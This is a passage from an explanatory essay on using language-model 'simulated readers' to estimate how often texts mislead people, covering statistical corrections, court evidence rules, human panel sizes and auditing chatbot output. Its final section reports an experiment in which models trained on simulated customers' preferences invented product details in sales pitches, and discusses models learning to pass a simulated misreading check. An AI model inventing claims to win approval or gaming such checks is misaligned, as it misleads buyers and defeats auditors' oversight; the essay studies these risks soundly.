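The average correction is about 3.7 points. Adding it to the simulated rate for a new misleading text gives 7.7%, so the text would pass a 10% limit although it misleads a fifth of its readers. The clear texts dominate the average, so a correction can look accurate across the test set and still fail on the misleading texts. The developer therefore has to fit the correction on texts that mislead people, preferably in the same way the new text might. But adding the 16 points missing from the misleading text's rate to every text would give clear texts a rate of 18%, and they would fail the limit too.

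A correction that varies with the simulated rate could avoid both errors by converting 2% to 5% and 4% to 20%. It would work only if the simulation reliably gave misleading texts higher rates than clear ones, and the weak correlations in the Norwegian study are a reason to doubt this. More generally, *This human study did not involve human subjects* explains that good agreement on tested scenarios supports conclusions about new ones only under strict conditions, such as when researchers define the full set of scenarios and test a random sample from it. A developer could sample a chatbot's answers this way to estimate how often they mislead people overall, but this would not identify the misleading ones.

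Past data may at least help decide where to use human readers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on earlier surveys to predict, from a question's wording, how much uncertainty the simulation would leave. They then assigned more people to the questions with the most predicted uncertainty. Together with the correction, this reduced the squared error by 10% to 11% without using more people. A similar method might work for texts if the earlier surveys included enough misleading ones.

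### Misreadings that nobody has thought of

The human-sample correction is the best of these remedies for measuring a known misreading, but it cannot discover a new one because it covers only the false claims the researcher asks about. Random flipping adds wrong answers that don't reflect any mistaken belief. A simulator trained on past errors might suggest a familiar misreading in a new setting, such as the belief that a different brand's pasta is made from Italian wheat.

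To find an unforeseen misreading, a researcher has to ask readers an open question and look for claims that the text does not support. Simulated readers can answer such questions too. For example, one with a small memory could describe a product after losing the small print, and a free-text answer would record any odd conclusion that a list of options leaves out. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a similar use, in which researchers simulate a planned study to reveal possible misunderstandings and then test for them in people. Many of the misreadings suggested by a simulation could be false alarms. In one large replication project that the paper cites, some models produced significant results for as many as 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A human survey can rule out false alarms, but it will not detect a misreading that it does not test for.

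Asking real people an open question fills some of that gap, though it can greatly understate how common a misreading is, as it did in the Aspercreme case. If 3% of readers would mention a false claim unprompted, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one person in a sample of 200 will mention it. The researcher can then ask a new sample about that claim directly, with a control group, to find out how many people believe it.

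## What can an auditor or a court do with a simulated misreading rate?

Weemaes and colleagues, who run surveys for lawsuits at the consulting firm Brattle Group, propose simulating a survey early in a case to help decide whether to commission a survey of real people and how to design it. The simulation would not serve as evidence, but it could show whether a question is clear and neutral, or whether the results depend heavily on the survey's structure. If the relevant consumers are few or hard to reach, it could also suggest whether subgroups are likely to answer differently, without using up people needed for the real survey.

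Testing questions this way seems sensible, because a bad suggestion does little harm. Using simulations to decide whether to survey people at all is riskier. If a lawyer decides against a survey because only 2% of simulated shoppers misread a label, nobody will find out if 15% of real shoppers do. Using simulations to look for subgroups is also risky, because they can exaggerate differences between groups and lose the variation within them. The only limitation Weemaes and colleagues discuss in detail is that simulations may inherit biases from survey data, such as people's tendency to overstate socially valued traits. They are now studying this, but they don't mention lost variation.

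The same tool could also make human surveys worse. An expert could try 50 wordings on simulated shoppers overnight, then give real shoppers the one that produced the most misreaders, or the fewest, and the other side would see only the final questionnaire.

### What the rules of evidence require

A search found no court ruling on simulated respondents and no official guidance about them, although professional survey bodies may have issued some. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and apply reliable methods reliably. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, says that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion.

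The committee also drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. After public comment, it revised the draft so that the party would ordinarily need an expert, and postponed a decision. Its parent committee took no action in June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. The delay should matter little for simulated surveys, since a party would almost certainly present one through an expert.

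The closest dispute so far is in a copyright case, where authors want to use an expert who relied on a language model to test whether an AI system had memorized their work. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports their argument that his use of the model is no reason to exclude him. That is only one side's view, and the case doesn't involve a survey.

Even surveys of real people can fail in court. Multiple Energy Technologies sued Under Armour over claims about clothing that contains a material called Celliant. The judge let Under Armour's expert testify about a survey with 300 people in the test group and 300 in the control group, although 20 respondents worked in the industry (Tushnet (2025), *materiality survey is in*). Eighteen months later, the judge excluded two of Multiple Energy's experts, apparently including the one who had surveyed people about Under Armour's web page, and Under Armour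 defeated the false-advertising claim (Tushnet (2026), *Under Armour defeats Lanham Act claim, must continue to fight tortious interference*). An expert with a simulated survey would face the same objections to its design, and would also have to show that simulated shoppers misread text about as often as real ones do. There seems to be no published test on advertisements to cite.

### When small changes reverse the answer

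The most detailed legal critique of relying on language models to read texts is *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein. They criticize "generative interpretation", in which a judge asks a model what a contract or statute means. They argue that its supporters have not shown that it gives stable results, or that those results measure meaning.

Grimmelmann and colleagues retested a question about a prenuptial agreement under which the payment depended on when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later. Arbel and David Hoffman had asked an OpenAI model which filing counted, and it gave the word "second" a probability of 94.7% and "first" 0.7%. In the retest, a later OpenAI model gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second". But when its answer began with "the date of the" instead of "the", "second" became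 five times as likely as "first".

They also repeated a judge's question about whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. When they began by asking for the "ordinary meaning" of landscaping, as the judge had, GPT-3.5's answer was yes about twice as often as no. When they began with "whats landscaping mean?", the answer was no six times as often as yes. Human surveys also depend on wording, as both sides' surveys did in the Barilla case, but few survey experts would expect a missing apostrophe and a casual tone to reverse the result.

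These models are old, and newer ones may be steadier. Asking several models is only a partial check because they can share a bias. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both tended to choose option A in the divorce question, whichever answer it contained. Asking one model many times doesn't help much either. Grimmelman and colleagues cite Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert's point that variation between runs is like one person answering the same question repeatedly, so it doesn't show how different people would answer. Persona prompts, which are meant to solve that problem, restore only part of the missing variation.

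The second objection is weaker for misreading rates than for contracts. Grimmelman and colleagues point out that no experiment can show whether a model has found the correct legal meaning, because nobody has an independent record of it. But researchers can survey readers to find out how many misread a label, then check a simulation against the survey. The simulation may fail that check. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared ChatGPT's answers about statutory terms with a survey of 2,800 English speakers, and three of their four ways of asking ChatGPT gave significantly different results from the survey.

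Grimmelman and colleagues do not object to litigants offering such evidence, because the other side can challenge the choice of model, prompt and statistics. They see trademark surveys as the example to follow, since experts spent decades standardizing them and courts still treat them as only one kind of evidence. A company that audits its own chatbot has no opponent to challenge these choices. It could at least choose the models, personas, questions and pass mark before seeing any results, so it can't keep adjusting them until a text passes.

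### Alarms and all-clears

Simulated readers can miss people who are misled, so an auditor might investigate a text when the simulation finds that it misleads, but treat a finding that it misleads nobody as only weak evidence that it is safe. Whether this approach is right depends on how often the simulation raises false alarms.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts mislead a significant minority of people, so a text chosen at random has a 5% chance of being misleading. The table shows what an auditor would learn from three simulations.

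| Simulation | Misleading texts flagged | Clear texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text misleads | Chance that a passed text misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely finds misreaders | 20% | 2% | 34% | 4.1% |
| Finds misreaders everywhere | 60% | 40% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Works well | 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The proposed rule fits the first simulation, which shows what would happen if models read more accurately than people. An alarm raises the chance that the text misleads people from 5% to 34%, while an all-clear barely changes it. In the second simulation, neither result is very informative, and more than nine in ten alarms are false. That could happen if models react too strongly to wording, as they did in several experiments. Nobody knows which row describes today's models when they read advertisements, so an alarm is better treated as a reason to test the text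 on people than as a finding.

The stronger reason for treating the results differently is that some mistakes do more harm than others. An auditor who follows up a false alarm runs a small human survey, whereas a false all-clear lets the misleading text go out to its readers. A false alarm is more serious in court, because it could make a seller defend a harmless label for years.

Apart from the percentages, an alarm can also give the auditor specific reasoning to check, which an all-clear does not. If a simulated shopper's answer includes the reasoning that the pasta must contain Italian wheat because the box says "Italy's", the auditor can test that claim and judge whether a real shopper might reason that way.

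An auditor could estimate the figures in the table by mixing in texts that researchers have already tested on people and counting how many of the misleading ones the simulation flags. The texts should be obscure or new. A model's training data probably includes accounts of the Listerine label and ECM's plastic bags, so the model might flag them because it has memorized the cases.

### Are the missing readers unreasonable?

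The law counts only reasonable interpretations, so a company might argue that the readers its simulation misses are careless or eccentric and would not count anyway. Suppose 12% of people misread a text but only 2% of simulated readers do, and the legal threshold is 10%. For the argument to work, the company would have to show that at least some of the missed readers are unreasonable.

Models tend to miss readers who skim, who lack knowledge the model uses, or whose answer is unusual for someone of their age and education. They do not miss these readers for being unreasonable. The FTC makes allowance for skimming, and the other two kinds of reader can also read a text reasonably.

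Some of the missing readers may not matter legally. Subtracting the control group's misreading rate already removes those who only guessed. Giri and Herscovici note that when a statement is literally true, a survey showing that consumers misunderstand it can inform a court's decision but generally doesn't settle it. A court could therefore know that 15% of people misread a true slogan and still rule for the seller.

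But then the court would know how many people it was disregarding, and why. Barilla's expert was similarly open about excluding confused respondents, and reported the misreading rate with and without them. The shoppers' lawyers could argue that confused people buy pasta too. A simulation that never produces confused shoppers also leaves them out, but with no stated reason or number.

The objection does suggest one modest use for a simulation. Ohlhausen wanted the FTC to have grounds other than a headcount for finding an interpretation reasonable. If simulated shoppers often draw the same inference and explain it sensibly, the inference is probably not absurd. Arbel's proposal to use models as evidence of ordinary people's judgments relies on a similar idea. But an inference that simulated shoppers don't draw could still be a natural mistake, because the model may have information that real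 shoppers lack.

### What a few real people add

If 15% of a text's intended readers misread it, a panel of 20 independently recruited readers has about a 4% chance (0.85²⁰) of including no misreader. A human panel this small will therefore usually reveal a misreading that a simulation missed completely, as long as the researcher asks about it.

One misreading is not enough to show that a text is misleading, because that reader may have been guessing or not paying attention. The table compares two possible rules for deciding which texts to investigate further.

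| True misreading rate | At least one misreader among 20 | At least two among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% |
| 15% | 96% | 82% |
| 20% | 99% | 93% |

If 5% of people get the question wrong even for a clear text, the first rule would send almost two thirds of clear texts for further testing. The second would send about a quarter, but would miss 18% of the texts that mislead 15% of readers. The right choice depends on how many larger surveys the auditor can afford.

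Twenty people are too few to measure the misreading rate. If three of them misread the text, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With 300 people and a true rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If 5% of a control group of 300 also give the false answer, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of about 5. Under Armour's expert used groups of this size, and even they are barely large enough when the dispute is over whether 10% is too many.

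All of this assumes that the people resemble the intended readers and answer separately. Twenty of the developer's colleagues would not represent the patients a text is aimed at, and a panel of any size will miss people who are too busy to answer surveys. Twenty answers from one model are not a substitute either, because if the model can identify the pasta as American, all 20 simulated readers may do so.

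### Auditing a million answers

Testing each answer on even 20 people is impractical for a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, but simulated readers can help choose which answers to test. An auditor could have them write in their own words what they took from each answer in a large sample, then use software to group the claims that the answers don't support. If the phrase "more doctors recommend" appears in many answers about a product, and some simulated readers conclude that most doctors recommend it, the auditor can test that wording on people once instead of testing every answer that contains it.

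Panels of 20 people could then screen the suspicious wordings, and larger panels with a control group could estimate the misreading rate for the wordings that fail. If the simulation's answers correlate well enough with people's, a statistical correction could use them to make the estimates slightly more precise.

The auditor also needs to test some answers that the simulation passed, to find misleading ones it missed. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of these at random and has 20 people read each, for 6,000 interviews. Even if the panels could detect every misleading answer and found none, the auditor could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of the passed answers are misleading. If the simulation passes nearly everything, 1% is about 10,000 answers a day. This kind of audit can put an upper limit on the share of passed answers that are misleading, but it can't certify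 any particular answer.

### Training a model on simulated readers

A developer might go further and train the chatbot to write text that simulated readers like or understand. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested training on what simulated readers like. Two small open-weight models wrote sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products, using descriptions from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, read two pitches for each product, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the pitches that most of the simulated customers preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

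They tested the models on another 1,024 products and used GPT-4o to check each pitch against the product description.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
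| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The instructions had told the models to stay truthful.

The increases are small in absolute terms. For Llama trained on pitches and comments, the 14% rise that El and Zou highlight means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the rate was the same before and after training. The rise was clearer, from 2.44% to 3.58%, when El and Zou gave the simulated customers demographic profiles instead of biographies. But in a similar experiment with social media posts, Llama's rate of disinformation fell with training.

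Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the share in the simulation. So the simulation predicted people's choices well, at least on average. El and Zou did not test what either audience believed after reading the pitches. They suggest that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented details, which might reduce the problem.

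In El and Zou's experiment, simulated customers saw the pitches but not the facts, so an invented detail could win sales without any penalty. A developer could try to fix this by also penalizing pitches that simulated readers misread. This would probably leave a similar gap, because a pitch would not be penalized for causing a mistake that people make but simulated readers cannot. The experiment did not test this.

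For example, suppose a pitch's score is the percentage of simulated readers who would buy the product minus the percentage who misread the pitch. A plain pitch persuades 50% of them and a suggestive one persuades 54%. If 2% misread each pitch, the suggestive one scores 52 and the plain one 48. But if 3% of real people misread the plain pitch and 20% misread the suggestive one, using the human misreading rates would reverse the ranking, with 47 for the plain pitch and 34 for the suggestive one. Over many rounds, training on the simulated scores could favor suggestive wording without anyone intending it.

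If a developer penalizes a model during training for misreadings that simulated readers make, the model might mislead fewer people overall. But its simulated misreading rate would no longer be a fair test, because the model would have learned to write for those particular readers. Even a simulation that matched people well on ordinary text could fail to predict how people read that model's text. The developer would need to have people read a sample of the model's output after each round of training, and keep some of their answers out of the next round so that the model does not learn to pass that test too.
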